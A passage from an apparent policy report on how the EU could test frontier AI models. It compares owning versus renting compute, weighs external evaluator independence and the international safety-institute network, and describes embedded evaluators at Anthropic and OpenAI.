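Testing takes far less computing than training, so an EU test centre would not need anything like CFG's 200,000 superchips. Whether it should own its machines depends largely on how busy they would be. If a server costs *C* to buy and *r* an hour to run, and a similar one rents for *p* an hour, buying pays off after

$$h = \frac{C}{p-r}$$

hours of use. In a hypothetical case, a server costs €400,000 to buy and €4 an hour to run, and the rent is €24 an hour. Buying it pays off after 20,000 hours.

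| Share of the time in use | Years until buying pays off |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 2.3 |
| 50 per cent | 4.6 |
| 25 per cent | 9.1 |

New generations of AI chips appear every year or two, and regulators test in bursts, when a company releases a model or they receive a warning. Renting chips is therefore usually cheaper than owning them.

Security is the best argument for the EU owning the computers it uses for testing rather than renting them. Many of the largest cloud providers develop frontier models or invest in companies that do, so a test on their hardware could expose a model's weights to a competitor. *Compute for Good* suggests reserving time on the EU's existing supercomputers, which would avoid this problem if the operators could make those machines secure enough and free them at short notice.

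### Testing without an EU laboratory

The EU can also use outside evaluators, as it already does through contracts such as the one with FAR.AI for weapons risks. Contractors can start quickly and bring skills that the Commission lacks, but they may also work for AI companies, or hope to. The AI Office is therefore developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It discussed a draft with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Under the draft, an evaluator should be free of financial, managerial and operational influence from the company whose model it evaluates.

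National institutes could instead share the work through a network. In July 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published its third joint testing exercise. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests of AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The Record reported that the Commission has since committed the office to an evaluation network coordinated by the British institute. Members can compare methods and divide up the tests, but membership gives them no legal right to see a company's unreleased model.

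Evaluators placed inside the companies have the best access. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It compared the evaluators to resident bank examiners, who, unlike METR's staff, work for a public authority. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

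The AI Office is now studying the method and has invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks which internal models and records evaluators should see, when a company may redact their reports, and whether a regulator should grade them. It also raises the possibility of rotating individual evaluators, presumably because people who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share the company's view of its risks.

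Tanács considers voluntary commitments by AI companies insufficient. Members of Hungary's proposed team could stop work on a dangerous model, whereas METR's staff at Anthropic can only report what they find.
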